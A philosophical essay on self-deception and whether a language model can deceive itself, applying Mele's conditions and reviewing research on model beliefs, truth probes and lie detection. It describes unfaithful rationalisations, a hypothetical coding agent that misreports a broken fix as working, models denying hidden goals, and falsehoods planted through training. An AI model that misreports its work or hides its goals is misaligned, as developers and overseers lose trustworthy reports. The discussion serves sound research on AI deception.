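Other critics think Mele leaves out the tension in self-deception between what people say and what they do or feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her test results, hurries away when her teacher tries to discuss her grades, and ignores an email about her performance that she dreads reading. To these critics, Ellen's behaviour suggests that she knows she is doing badly.

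Robert Audi built an account of self-deception around cases like that of a woman dying of cancer, an example quoted in *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* She has better than average medical knowledge and is aware of her long decline, but she has avoided letting her doctor give her a prognosis. She talks of recovery, apparently sincerely but without conviction, and often becomes depressed or anxious afterwards. According to Audi, a self-deceiver like her unconsciously believes the truth, and she is sincere when she says she will recover even though she does not believe it.

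*On the "Tension" Inherent in Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2012) describes examples from Eric Funkhouser. A balding man denies that he is bald, but he combs his hair over the bald patch and will not let his wife ruffle it. Nicole tells her friends and herself that her husband is not having an affair, but she avoids the places where she would find him with the other woman if reports of the affair were true. Funkhouser at first held that only deeply conflicted people like these were self-deceived, and that people who simply believed the falsehood were deluded.

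Mele replies that suspicion can produce much of the same behaviour as knowledge. He discusses Rorty's example of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who believes that she is free of the disease but makes a detailed will and writes unusually warm letters, as if she were saying goodbye. She may also believe that there is a significant chance she has cancer, which is compatible with believing that she doesn't. If she believes to a degree of 0.7 that she is free of cancer, she can give a probability of 0.3 to having it, which is enough to make a will worth writing.

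The same explanation fits Ellen and Nicole, because avoiding evidence makes at least as much sense for someone who suspects bad news as for someone who is sure of it. The explanation fits the balding man less well, because he takes care to hide something he has presumably seen in the mirror.

In his 2012 article, Mele added suspicion as a fifth condition, under which the person consciously believes at the time that there is a significant chance that not-p. He did not concede that self-deception requires it. In Mele's view, Rex, who misreads a rejection much as Don did, would still be self-deceived if he never felt any doubt, and so would a bigot who met the first four conditions without inner conflict. Michael Losonsky disagrees about the bigot because he thinks recurring doubts separate self-deception from mere prejudice. The fifth condition is especially hard to establish for a language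 model because it requires a conscious belief.

### Lynch: doubt and escapism

Lynch thinks that doubt is typical of self-deception and that a deflationary account should give it more weight. His evidence includes Kunda's caffeine study, in which women who consumed a lot of caffeine averaged about 3 on a six-point scale of how convinced they were, and the other students about 3.5. In a later replication with a nine-point scale, the averages were 5.6 and 6.72. The motive made people less convinced but did not divide them into believers and disbelievers.

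Lynch therefore replaces the false belief in Mele's conditions with an unwarranted degree of conviction. Suppose a man is seriously ill and wants to survive. On a scale from 0 to 10, impartial people would put their confidence that he will die of his illness at 9, but he puts his at 5. He does not believe that he will survive, but Lynch would still call him self-deceived if his desire had biased his reasoning and so caused the difference. He might both write a will and book a summer holiday. Both actions are sensible given his uncertainty, and he is irrational only in being so uncertain.

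This revision does not cover people who really know the truth, and Lynch argues that they are not self-deceived. He uses Tamar Gendler's example of a man who has been diagnosed with a terminal illness but insists that he is well. The man then takes a powerful drug that would cure the illness but harm anyone who didn't have it. His action is better evidence of what he believes than his words, because he lost nothing by saying he was well, even if it was false, but would have lost his chance of a cure by refusing the drug. Lynch agrees with Gendler that the man believed he was ill and was only pretending otherwise.

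Lynch calls this escapism, which means avoiding thoughts and reminders of an unpleasant truth one knows. He points out that if "self-deception" covered escapism too, hearing that Jones was deceiving himself would not tell us whether Jones knew the truth. Escapism also has little in common with ordinary deception, which typically leaves its victim with a false or unwarranted belief. Gendler, however, considers these cases the clearest examples of self-deception, and Funkhouser came to think that both kinds qualify.

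Whichever word one prefers, Lynch's test can help distinguish people who believe p from those who only say it. The test is to see what they will risk on the assumption that p is true. It works only when they have something to lose, though, and brief examples like Ellen's often leave out what the person would do in that situation.

### Avowal, pretence and states in between

If Gendler's patient is self-deceived but does not believe that he is well, he must have some other attitude towards p. Several philosophers have proposed one, and each proposal removes the static paradox because the person no longer has two contradictory beliefs. Audi proposes sincere avowal and Gendler proposes pretence. Andy Egan suggests a state between belief and desire, which he calls a "besire".

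Funkhouser, in his earlier work, and Jordi Fernández hold that the self-deceived person's false belief is about her own beliefs. On their view, Ellen does not believe that she is doing well, but she falsely believes that she believes it. This false belief explains what she says, while her belief about her grades explains what she avoids.

Others think there may be no fact about what Ellen believes. Eric Schwitzgebel describes people as "in-between believing" when they neither fully believe something nor fully fail to believe it. Funkhouser later said something similar about deeply conflicted self-deceivers. Chan and Rowbottom suggest instead that the self-deceiver's confidence rises and falls. A husband who trusts his wife loses confidence when he meets threatening evidence. His despair then turns his attention to signs of her love, and he ends up more confident than his evidence warrants.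 Throughout, he gives some credence to both p and not-p, which is ordinary uncertainty rather than a contradiction.

Accounts of self-deception as pretence face the dynamic paradox. A pretence that the person recognised would not comfort him, so Stephen Darwall says that the self-deceiver must also pretend that he is not pretending. Gibson asks what hides this second pretence. A third would also need hiding, and so on without end. Mele and Lynch object more generally to theories on which the self-deceiver does not believe that p, because someone who merely says or pretends that p is true does not seem to have been deceived.

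### Mistakes about oneself

Richard Holton thinks that self-deceivers must be wrong about themselves, and that Mele's original conditions do not guarantee this. A woman could acquire a false belief through motivated bias and freely admit that she ignores certain data because they would undermine a belief she cherishes. Holton would call her wilfully ignorant. If she were self-deceived, she would probably deny that she was ignoring anything.

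Dion Scott-Kakures makes a related point with the example of a hungry cat. The cat hears a noise, mistakes it for food falling into her bowl, and runs to the room it came from. If cats have beliefs, hunger helped give this one a false belief, and we could say that she treated data in a biased way. Yet it would be odd to call her self-deceived. Scott-Kakures thinks self-deception requires reflective reasoning. The self-deceiver thinks she is following reasons, but a desire is directing her inquiry.

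Mele says he has no objection to adding a sixth condition, which requires that the belief be a product of "reflective, critical reasoning" and that the person be wrong in regarding that reasoning as properly directed. This condition excludes the cat, and also the woman in Holton's example if she knows that her reasoning is lopsided.

Fernández objects that Mele's sixth condition also excludes people who never reflect on their reasons for believing something. Twelve-year-old Beth may be one of them. But Mele's conditions are only meant to be jointly sufficient, so Beth could fail the sixth and still be self-deceived. Fernández also objects that the condition concerns only how people arrive at their beliefs, so it doesn't cover people who are mistaken about which beliefs they have, as he thinks Ellen is.

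The two additions do not weaken Mele's case against the traditional model, because someone could meet all six conditions without intending to deceive himself or believing not-p. He would have some doubt about p, reason about it at length, and wrongly think he was being fair.

### Deception as a function

Krstić argues that deflationary accounts leave the deception out of self-deception. He thinks misleading someone by mistake is not deceiving them, so Mele did not deceive his son about the keys. Sid's belief about Roz, as Mele explains it, is also a mistake, because Sid misreads the evidence while trying to interpret it correctly.

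Krstić defines deception by its function rather than by the deceiver's intention. A behaviour's function is roughly what natural selection, or a comparable process, recently selected it for doing. For example, female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The flash's function is to mislead the males, though the female need not know that it does.

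Krstić's human example comes from Renaissance Venice, where some women used an extract of belladonna, a poisonous plant, to enlarge their pupils and look beautiful. He says large pupils are attractive because they create an unconscious impression of sexual interest. The women wanted to look beautiful but did not know that they were achieving this by misleading people.

He applies the same idea to self-deception. A person deceives himself about p by behaving in a certain way if and only if:

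1. he behaves in that way because of a desire, emotion or interest, or as part of a strategy that need not be conscious;
2. the function of the behaviour in that context is to mislead;
3. the behaviour misleads him about p as a result.

A man who is bad at his job might blame his boss for his failures. He may notice that this makes him feel better without realising that it does so by misleading him, so he has no plan that he must hide from himself. The account also allows for intentional self-deception, because intentional behaviour can have the function of misleading too.

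Krstić says that Sid meets these conditions because his rationalisations have the function of misleading him. So he and Mele both count Sid as self-deceived, but for different reasons. If the function of Sid's reasoning is just to avoid costly errors, as on Mele's error-cost account, it misleads him only as a side effect, and Krstić would call the result a mistake. Krstić's account therefore needs a way to discover the function of a person's reasoning, and he acknowledges that this work is unfinished. Looking away from something unpleasant, for example, might have the function of misleading oneself or might be an involuntary response to stress.

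Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, develops the view at greater length. Self-deceivers need not benefit from their deception, and their beliefs need not be unjustified. He mentions parents who convince themselves that they are to blame for a child's death from leukaemia, a belief that seems only to harm them.

Reward in training also selects some behaviours over others. The functional analysis might therefore apply to a language model that did not intend to mislead itself, provided something in the model counted as a desire, an interest or a strategy.

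### What ordinary speakers count as self-deception

Mele and Audi both say they are describing self-deception as people ordinarily understand it. *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure* (2024) tested this claim in three experiments, using versions of Mele's stories about Beth, Don, Sid and a campaign worker called Betty.

In the first experiment, 160 adults rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that each of four stories was a case of self-deception. The researchers varied whether the character already knew the truth, whether she intended to make herself believe the falsehood, and whether she ended up believing it. Ending up with the false belief raised ratings by about 14 points, knowing the truth beforehand by about 8, and the intention by about 6. None of the three was necessary, since the average rating was above 50 in all eight combinations.

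The result for intention needs some caution because participants tended to attribute an intention even when the story denied it. They rated the character's wish to make herself believe the falsehood at 68 out of 100 in those stories and at 89 in the stories that included the intention.

The second experiment, with 304 participants, varied the cause of the error. When a motive caused the error, ratings were about 5 points higher than when a cold bias did, and about 10 points higher than when the cause was an outside accident, such as missing photographs. As before, acquiring the false belief made a larger difference, raising ratings by about 13 points. These results give some support to Mele's emphasis on motive and false belief, but participants did not treat either as necessary.

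Averages like these could hide two groups of people, each applying its own strict definition. So in the third experiment, 110 people each gave yes-or-no answers about 48 cases, and the researchers analysed each person's answers separately. They compared a model with strict necessary and sufficient conditions against a "prototype" model, in which each feature independently makes a yes more likely. The prototype model fitted better for 49 people and the strict model for 13. For the other 48, neither was clearly better.

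The best prototype model for ten of the participants shows how someone could be unsure whether a case like Beth's is self-deception. It starts from a score of −5.70 and adds 3.58 if the character acquires the false belief, 2.33 if she intends to, 2.13 if she is biased and 1.47 if she already knew the truth. A score of *x* gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*x*) that the person will call the case self-deception. With all four features, the probability is 0.98. With only the bias and the false belief, which is close to what Mele thinks is enough, the score is 0.01 and the probability is 0.50.

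## Three answers to whether a trained model can deceive itself

No published paper seems to apply Mele's conditions to a language model. Most research on deception by models is about models that mislead somebody else. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies deceptive outputs partly by audience, and its audiences are developers, evaluators and users, not the model itself.

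Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) come closest to a published "yes" in a short passage of *AI Deception*. They suggest that self-deception "may have begun to emerge" in models whose stated reasoning does not reflect what drives their answers. Their evidence comes from experiments by Turpin and colleagues. In one, option (a) was the right answer to every example question, and the model made up convoluted reasons why (a) was right for a new question. In another, a model had to say which of two people was trying to buy drugs. It cited details of their behaviour, but its choice depended on their race and gender.

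These cases fit Mele's account only partly. The explanations are rationalisations, but nothing suggests that the model had any stake in (a) being correct. A habit picked up from a run of examples is a cold bias, and a stereotype absorbed from training text looks like one too. Park and colleagues take their idea of self-deception from the biologist Robert Trivers, not from Mele, and they admit that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

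Philosophers have published definitions and arguments that suggest three answers, but the step from these to a verdict on self-deception is a reconstruction. The first answer is that a model can deceive itself if belief-like and desire-like states are enough. The second is that it can't if it only plays a role or continues a text, because then it has no belief to distort and no motive of its own. The third is that it can, but only if it also represents the truth that it denies.

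### Yes, if belief-like and desire-like states are enough

The philosopher Tom-Felix Thormann offers a way to discuss deception by AI systems without first settling whether they have minds. In a draft paper, Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, defines "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are generalized versions of beliefs and desires. A system has them if its internal states meet two requirements:

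1. A g-belief that things are a certain way and a g-desire for some outcome together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about the outcome, if things are that way.
2. The two can vary separately. The same g-desire with a sufficiently different g-belief would cause different behaviour, and so would the same g-belief with a sufficiently different g-desire.

A state's "function" is what its designer meant it to do, or what training selected it to do. A g-belief can therefore be false, because a state can fail to perform its function.

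Thormann's examples show how little the definition requires. A table's legs serve to keep it stable so that people can sit at it, but the table has no g-beliefs because it can't do anything different when circumstances change. An animal's warning call doesn't meet the definition either if it always triggers the same flight. A thermostat does, because it registers a temperature and has a target, either can change without the other, and together they determine whether the heating comes on. Its g-beliefs and g-desires are all about temperature, and nobody would say it has a mind.

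One of Thormann's cases comes close to self-deception. If developers train a chatbot to satisfy its users, g-believing that every user's idea is brilliant might be useful to it. That g-belief would often be false, as Mele's first condition requires. But training might simply have installed it, whereas the second and third conditions require the chatbot to reach its opinion of an idea by treating the evidence about that idea in a biased way.

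Thormann uses g-beliefs and g-desires to define strategic deception of one agent by another. The deceiver g-believes not-p, g-desires that the other agent believe p, and g-believes that its behaviour will have this effect. If deceiver and victim were the same system, it would have to g-believe both p and not-p and also act on a plan to mislead itself. This is the traditional model of self-deception, with both of its paradoxes. Anyone who wants to answer yes should therefore use Thormann's g-beliefs and g-desires in Mele's conditions, but not Thormann's definition of deception.

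Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, requires even less of a deceiver. On this account, a system can deceive if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. As Thormann explains, Dung counts a system as having a goal if saying so helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The deceiver needs no belief-like states. But a self-deceiver is also the victim, who must have a false belief, so Dung's account could at most supply the motive.

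Critics may suspect that a model counts as self-deceived only because of how the terms are defined. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* describes weakening the definition of deception, so that AI systems can deceive without the usual psychological states, as a "tempting move". Thormann accepts that a g-belief is less than a belief, so a model that met Mele's conditions with g-beliefs and g-desires would not automatically be self-deceived in Mele's sense. The best argument for calling it self-deceived is that these states would explain its behaviour as Sam's belief and desire explain his. The model would misread the evidence because of what it g-desired, and then act on that misreading.

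### Mele's six conditions in a model

Each of Mele's conditions has a possible counterpart in a language model, and each counterpart is open to dispute.

| Mele's condition | What might meet it in a model | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The belief that p is false | A false g-belief that p | Whether any state of a model is a belief |
| 2. A motive biases the treatment of data | A trained-in preference changes how the model looks for, attends to or weighs evidence | Whether a trained-in preference is a motive |
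| 3. The biased treatment causes the belief in a nondeviant way | The skewed weighing produces the g-belief, and not by a fluke | Whether the reasoning a model writes out is what led to its conclusion |
| 4. The person's data support not-p better than p | The text and test results in front of the model favour not-p | Whether material from training also counts as the model's data |
| 5. The person consciously believes there is a significant chance that not-p | At best, the model gives not-p a substantial probability that it can use in reasoning | Whether models are conscious of anything |
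| 6. The belief results from reflective, critical reasoning that the person wrongly regards as properly directed | The model reaches p through a chain of thought and wrongly represents that reasoning as fair | Whether a model has any view of its own reasoning |

Training can build a false belief-like state into a model's weights, or the model can form one while working on a single task. Mele's conditions are easier to apply in the second case, because the evidence is the text in front of the model, which an impartial judge can read. A model that picked up a falsehood in training may have processed far more text that supported the truth, but it doesn't keep that text to consult later, so it is unclear whether the text counts as data the model possesses, as the fourth condition requires. Mele does not think that condition is necessary, so this uncertainty doesn't exclude such a model.

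The fifth condition is a bigger obstacle because of the word "consciously". Thormann's g-beliefs need not be conscious, so they can't meet it. An agent in the experiment by Taraz and colleagues wrote that a claim would contradict Carol's own assessment. This looks like doubt, but it isn't evidence that the agent consciously doubted the claim. However, the six conditions are jointly sufficient, not necessary, and Mele counts Rex as self-deceived although he fails the fifth. If no model is conscious, none meets all six conditions, but it doesn't follow that none is self-deceived.

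To meet the sixth condition, a model must be mistaken about its own reasoning. One test is to ask the model whether it weighed the evidence fairly. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms (2026)* points out that a model's explanations of its earlier answers give no privileged access to what caused those answers. This limitation matters less here, because the condition requires the model to be wrong about its reasoning. It is harder to show that the model believes the statement "I weighed this fairly" and is not just producing a typical explanation.

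### A coding agent and a failing test

An invented example shows what a "yes" would involve. A coding agent, a model that writes and tests software, has tried to fix a bug in a program. Let p be the claim that the fix works. Before testing it, the agent reasonably gives p odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

The agent then runs a test, and the test fails. A failure is 20 times as likely if the fix doesn't work as it is if the fix does work. To update the odds, one divides them by 20:

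- 4 ÷ 20 = 1/5, so the odds are now 1 to 5 and the probability of p is 1/6, or about 0.17.

But training has rewarded this agent for successful repairs and left it with a tendency to conclude that its repairs succeed. It remarks in its chain of thought that tests like this one often fail for unrelated reasons, and it treats the failure as only 2 to 1 against the fix:

- 4 ÷ 2 = 2, so the odds are 2 to 1 and the probability of p is 2/3, or about 0.67.

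Mele counts a degree of belief above 0.5 as belief, so the agent now believes that its fix works. It would have believed this if it had given the failing test any weight below 4 to 1. If it had treated the failure as 5 to 1 against the fix, its degree of belief would have been 4/9, or about 0.44, and on Mele's reading it would not have believed that the fix works. Lynch could still call it self-deceived, because its conviction would be well above the 0.17 that the evidence warrants.

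The numbers alone don't make this self-deception, partly because the fix also has to be broken. On this evidence, about one fix in six will work despite the failing test, and in those cases the agent is right by luck.

The figure of 2/3 must also describe what the agent believes rather than what it writes. If the agent had reached 1/6 but reported success because such reports had earned reward, it would have no false belief about the fix, and only the developer who read the report could be deceived. If the agent believes the fix works, we would expect it to rely on the fix in later work, for example by building other parts of the program on it.

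Next, the preference for success must be why the agent discounted the test. The agent may instead have learned from thousands of software projects with unreliable tests, and would dismiss a failing test on somebody else's code just as readily. That would be a cold bias, however large the error. If it gives the same failure full weight when another agent wrote the fix, the case looks more like that of Don, who misread the referees' comments because the article was his own. Even then, one would need to argue that a preference acquired in training is a motive.

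Finally, the discounting has to lead to the belief in a normal way. The agent might dismiss the failure and leave a note saying so, and a faulty tool might then misread the note and report that every test has passed. If the agent now believes the fix works because it trusts the tool, its bias helped cause the belief, but the belief looks like an honest mistake.

If all this holds, the agent meets Mele's first four conditions, since its evidence favours not-p by 5 to 1. Neither paradox arises, because the agent needs no plan to fool itself and never believes that the fix is broken, since its probability for not-p rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Like Dr Androvna, it can believe p while thinking there is a real chance of not-p. To meet the fifth condition, it would have to believe consciously that this chance was significant.

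### Whether any skewed classifier would count

A critic could object that if the coding agent qualifies, so does any program that leans towards one answer. For example, the developers of a classifier that screens patients for a disease might think that missing a case is ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. They could build this judgment into the classifier in two ways.

They could leave the classifier's probability estimates alone and lower the threshold for raising the alarm. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should flag anyone whose probability of disease is above 1/11. It will flag many healthy people as a precaution, but it has no false belief about a healthy patient whose estimate is 0.2, because that estimate matches the evidence.

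The developers could instead count each diseased patient in the training data ten times. This multiplies the odds of disease by ten, so a patient who should get odds of 1 to 4 gets 10 to 4, and the estimate rises from 0.2 to about 0.71. If the patient is healthy, this estimate is both wrong and contrary to the evidence. But the second condition requires a motive, and the motive here belongs to the developers. Like Thormann's table, the finished classifier contains nothing that acts as a g-desire, because no state in it could change its behaviour without changing its estimates.

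So not every skewed classifier meets Mele's four conditions for self-deception. But a supporter of the "yes" answer who uses this defence can't also claim that reward in training is enough by itself to give the coding agent a motive, because ten-fold counting would then give the classifier one too.

A faulty thermostat is harder to exclude. Suppose turning up its target also raises the temperature it registers. The room is at 17 degrees and the sensor's signal is correct, but with the target at 21 the thermostat registers 21 and leaves the heating off. It has a false g-belief, and its g-desire produced that g-belief by distorting data that supported the truth. A wiring fault might count as a deviant cause, but Mele hasn't said exactly what makes a cause deviant. With g-beliefs and g-desires in place of beliefs and desires, the thermostat seems to meet all four conditions, but it would be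 absurd to call it self-deceived.

Mele faced a similar problem with the hungry cat and replied that he had meant something narrower by "treating" data than simple misperception. The sixth condition, which excludes the cat, also excludes the thermostat, because a thermostat doesn't reason. A supporter of the "yes" answer should probably adopt that condition or something close to it. The coding agent might still qualify, since it reasons about the failing test, but only if that reasoning shaped its conclusion and the agent wrongly regards the reasoning as fair.

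### No, if the model is only playing a role

Many researchers would reject the question before considering Mele's conditions. Street and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call people "deflationists" if they think it is always a mistake to attribute mental states to language models. The name is confusing here because Mele's account of self-deception is also called deflationary, but it might allow a "yes" that deflationists about models reject.

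In *Mask or Mind?*, Berger (now Thormann) and Leonard Dung (2026) compare the main views on which a model's humanlike behaviour is less than it seems, starting with the "parrot" view of Emily Bender and colleagues. On this view, a model repeats patterns of words from its training text, its output means nothing, and describing the model in mental terms is misleading. The coding agent's sentence about unreliable tests would be a likely continuation of the text so far, and the agent would have no belief for a preference to distort.

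Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a more generous view in 2023. They thought it useful to describe a model's output in terms of beliefs and desires, if these belong to a character the model is playing. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he took him for Claudius, without saying that the actor made this mistake. Similarly, an "assistant" character might deceive itself about a fix without the model deceiving itself. Berger and Dung note that Shanahan's position may since have changed.

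Sam, Don and Sid, the characters in Mele's examples, are fictional. We readily call them self-deceived without concluding that Mele, who made them up, is self-deceived about Sally. On the role-play view, a model is related to the self-deceived assistant it plays roughly as Mele is related to Sam.

In a 2026 version of the view, Samuel Marks and colleagues add that a model learns to simulate many characters when it learns to predict text, and that later training selects and refines the assistant. They leave open whether the model also has mental states of its own. Other researchers think models role-play only in some situations. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) are willing to attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict its behaviour. But they warn that a model's beliefs change easily with context,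 and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

The role-play answer is most convincing when the role is easy to drop. If the coding agent takes the failing test seriously as soon as someone tells it to act as a cautious reviewer, its confidence in the fix looks like part of a performance. But Berger and Dung also discuss the philosopher David Chalmers's argument about roles that a model never drops. If a model always behaves as the assistant would, given the assistant's beliefs and desires, then saying that it merely plays the assistant doesn't help predict what it will do. Chalmers concludes that such a model "realizes" the character, meaning that it has the character's beliefs and desires, at least in the sense in which having them is a matter of behavior. Someone who thinks that beliefs depend on internal mechanisms could resist this conclusion,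 but would have to say what differs inside the model.

Berger and Dung report recent evidence on both sides. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that an internal signal for whether a claim is true changes with the character the model is playing, which suggests that the signal tracks the character's beliefs. But Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to stay in the assistant role during coding tasks and drift out of it in philosophical or emotional conversations. The coding agent is therefore among the harder cases to dismiss as a temporary performance.

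A supporter of the "no" answer can also concede that the model has beliefs but deny that it has a motive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* criticises researchers who inferred a hidden objective from a model's lopsided errors, because systematic error is not enough to show that an objective belongs to the model. Berger and Dung suggest a way to get better evidence. Behaviour that comes from a model's own desires should respond to incentives, whereas role-play should respond more to what the prompt and the training text imply about the character. If the coding agent discounts failing tests more heavily when more depends on success, that is some evidence of a motive. If it does so mainly when the prompt describes it as a cocky programmer, that supports the role-play answer. A model might also play a character who responds to incentives, so the experiment needs to vary both the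 incentives and the character description.

### Only if the model also represents the truth

The role-play dispute is about what models are like, but philosophers who accept the dual-belief requirement disagree with Mele about what self-deception is, so no discovery about models could settle their disagreement. They could grant that the coding agent has beliefs and a motive and still call it merely biased rather than self-deceived, because it never believed that its fix was broken.

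This answer is a reconstruction from the critics of Mele who, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, think people like Ellen must know the truth at some level. The obvious counterpart is a model that represents not-p as true internally while reasoning and answering as though p were true. Researchers can look for such a mismatch with truth probes, which is a practical advantage of this answer. The mismatch may also be fairly common. Shi and colleagues say that a model whose false outputs are a side effect of training may still encode the correct answer in its intermediate layers.

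However, a liar would show the same mismatch. Suppose a probe indicates that the coding agent gives p a probability of 1/6, while its chain of thought and its report both treat the fix as working. What would make this self-deception depends on which critic one follows:

- For Davidson, the agent must also believe p, and its belief in not-p must have helped to produce that belief.
- For Audi, the agent need not believe p at all, but its statement that the fix works must be sincere.
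- For Funkhouser in his earlier work, and for Fernández, the agent must wrongly believe that it believes p.

A probe for not-p would not by itself show that an agent meets any of these requirements. Researchers would also have to find out what the representation of not-p does, or what the agent represents about itself.

After one failure, the agent might stop running tests on its own fix but go on testing everyone else's. It could do this without believing that the fix is broken, if it gives the fix a one-in-three chance of failing and has a trained-in preference for success. A critic might infer from the agent's resemblance to Ellen that it knows the fix is broken, but Mele's answer about suspicion applies here too.

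## Whether a model believes the falsehoods it states

Mele's first condition requires a false belief, and a false statement is only weak evidence of one. The coding agent, for example, could report that its fix works without believing it.

Some sceptics think a model cannot believe anything because it only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses the goal of a system's training with how the system achieves it. Evolution selects for reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about some things. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Whether any model does so is then a question for experiment, and *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) takes the same position.

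### What would count as belief

Philosophers disagree about what an experimenter should look for when testing whether a model believes something. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts representationalist theories, which locate belief in a system's internal representations, with dispositionalist theories, which define it by behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. In their view, models do well on representation, but the evidence about dispositions is indecisive. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that attempts to read beliefs off a model's internals are too fragile and that researchers should start from behaviour.

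Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model, but they also require what they find there to affect behaviour. They set four standards for a belief-like representation:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives matching verdicts on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation.
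- Uniformity: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to a different degree. Accuracy is required even when the aim is to find false beliefs, because researchers have to identify the representation using settled facts before they can trust it to reveal an error. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against these standards. When they shifted activations along the directions their probes had found, the models' behaviour changed reliably, which is evidence that the models use these representations. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, including an undemanding form of functionalism, the view that a belief is whatever plays the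 role of one.

### Four tests and how they come apart

Researchers test whether a model represents a claim as true, stands by it when challenged, uses it in further reasoning, and treats it consistently in different contexts. A model can pass some of these tests and fail others.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the first three tests on falsehoods they had planted in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They planted each falsehood either with a persuasive prompt or by training the model on about 40,000 invented documents from a world in which it was true. Then they gave the model tasks in which the falsehood mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model to scrutinise its beliefs and had another model argue against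 it for four turns.

Prompting and training both led the model to reason from most of the falsehoods, and standard truth probes classified most of them as true. When challenged, the model tended to abandon the prompted falsehoods but kept most of the trained ones. So a model can reason from a claim, and a probe can classify the claim as true, even if the model will abandon it under pressure. The least plausible falsehoods were fragile even after training. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

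Standing by a claim doesn't show belief in it either, since a barrister can defend a client without believing him innocent. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their answers were to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. When the answers were deceptive, models reported more commitment to defending them than belief in their truth. But after being trained to answer questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue appeared, such as a female name, some models rated their own false answers as probably correct. As Asad and colleagues note, these self-reports do not establish what the models believe internally.

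The most thorough evidence on consistency comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), which asked models about each of 500 cases in 16 ways. In the medical cases, for example, some prompts asked for the probability that a patient had chronic kidney disease, and others asked for a decision about screening or offered a bet. If a model has a degree of belief about whether the patient has the disease, that one number should predict all its answers.

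Suppose the model's degree of belief that a patient has a disease is 0.4. It should take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, because that bet is worth taking at any probability above 1/3. It should also order a test if missing the disease would be twice as bad as a false alarm, because the threshold is again 1/3.

For the most capable models, a single number inferred from some answers predicted others, ranking 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Hypothetical bets were informative, although Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that bets could reveal a model's beliefs, because a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. Asking for a probability also worked well, recovering over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models.

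Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all this and still deny that a model's stated probability is a belief. They also did not train the models to prefer one answer about the cases, which self-deception would require. Their result gives some reason to take a capable model's stated probability seriously when nothing is biasing it towards a particular answer.

They also asked whether a belief belongs to a model or to an instance, meaning the model together with the text in front of it. They had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning the model had written. The coding agent's belief about its fix would likewise belong largely to one instance, so a researcher would learn little about it by asking a copy that had never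 seen the failing test.

### Working criteria and self-deceived models

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, needed a practical definition of belief because they were training probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model makes while believing them false. They count a model as believing a statement in a given context if any one of these holds:

1. The context contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a tool's output that says so.
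2. The context contains a pressure or incentive that, given the model's training, should lead it to deny the statement, and the model very probably affirms the statement once a minimal edit removes the pressure.
3. The model does well on training text that it could do well on only by taking the statement to be true.

These criteria are reasonable for building a lie detector, but the first two would misclassify people like Don as liars. Don dismissed the referees' sound objections to his article and complained about the referees. If their comments were clear evidence, the first criterion implies that he believed the objections were sound when he complained. The second implies the same, because he accepted the objections on a later, more impartial reading.

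But on Mele's account, we should expect bias to cause such a change of mind, so the change doesn't show that Don believed the truth all along. A coding agent that would take a failing test seriously if nothing depended on it may be lying about its fix or self-deceived. Anyone who labels transcripts by the second criterion will record both cases as lies.

The third criterion avoids this difficulty and allows for false beliefs produced by training. In one experiment that relied on special training, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so its denial was a lie and the other model's was true. The researchers removed the models' reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Given one lie and one true denial, their best probe would still score the lie higher 99.5% of the time. Activations can therefore carry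 information about a model's state that its words don't reveal.

### When the context changes the belief

Researchers often find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives an example where this assumption probably fails. In a prompt, the researchers told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, and ordinary questioning rarely got it to say anything else. When they instead gave it a far-fetched role, such as a secret agent under the White House, it almost always stated its real identity once told to stop role-playing. Asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have a lasting effect either.

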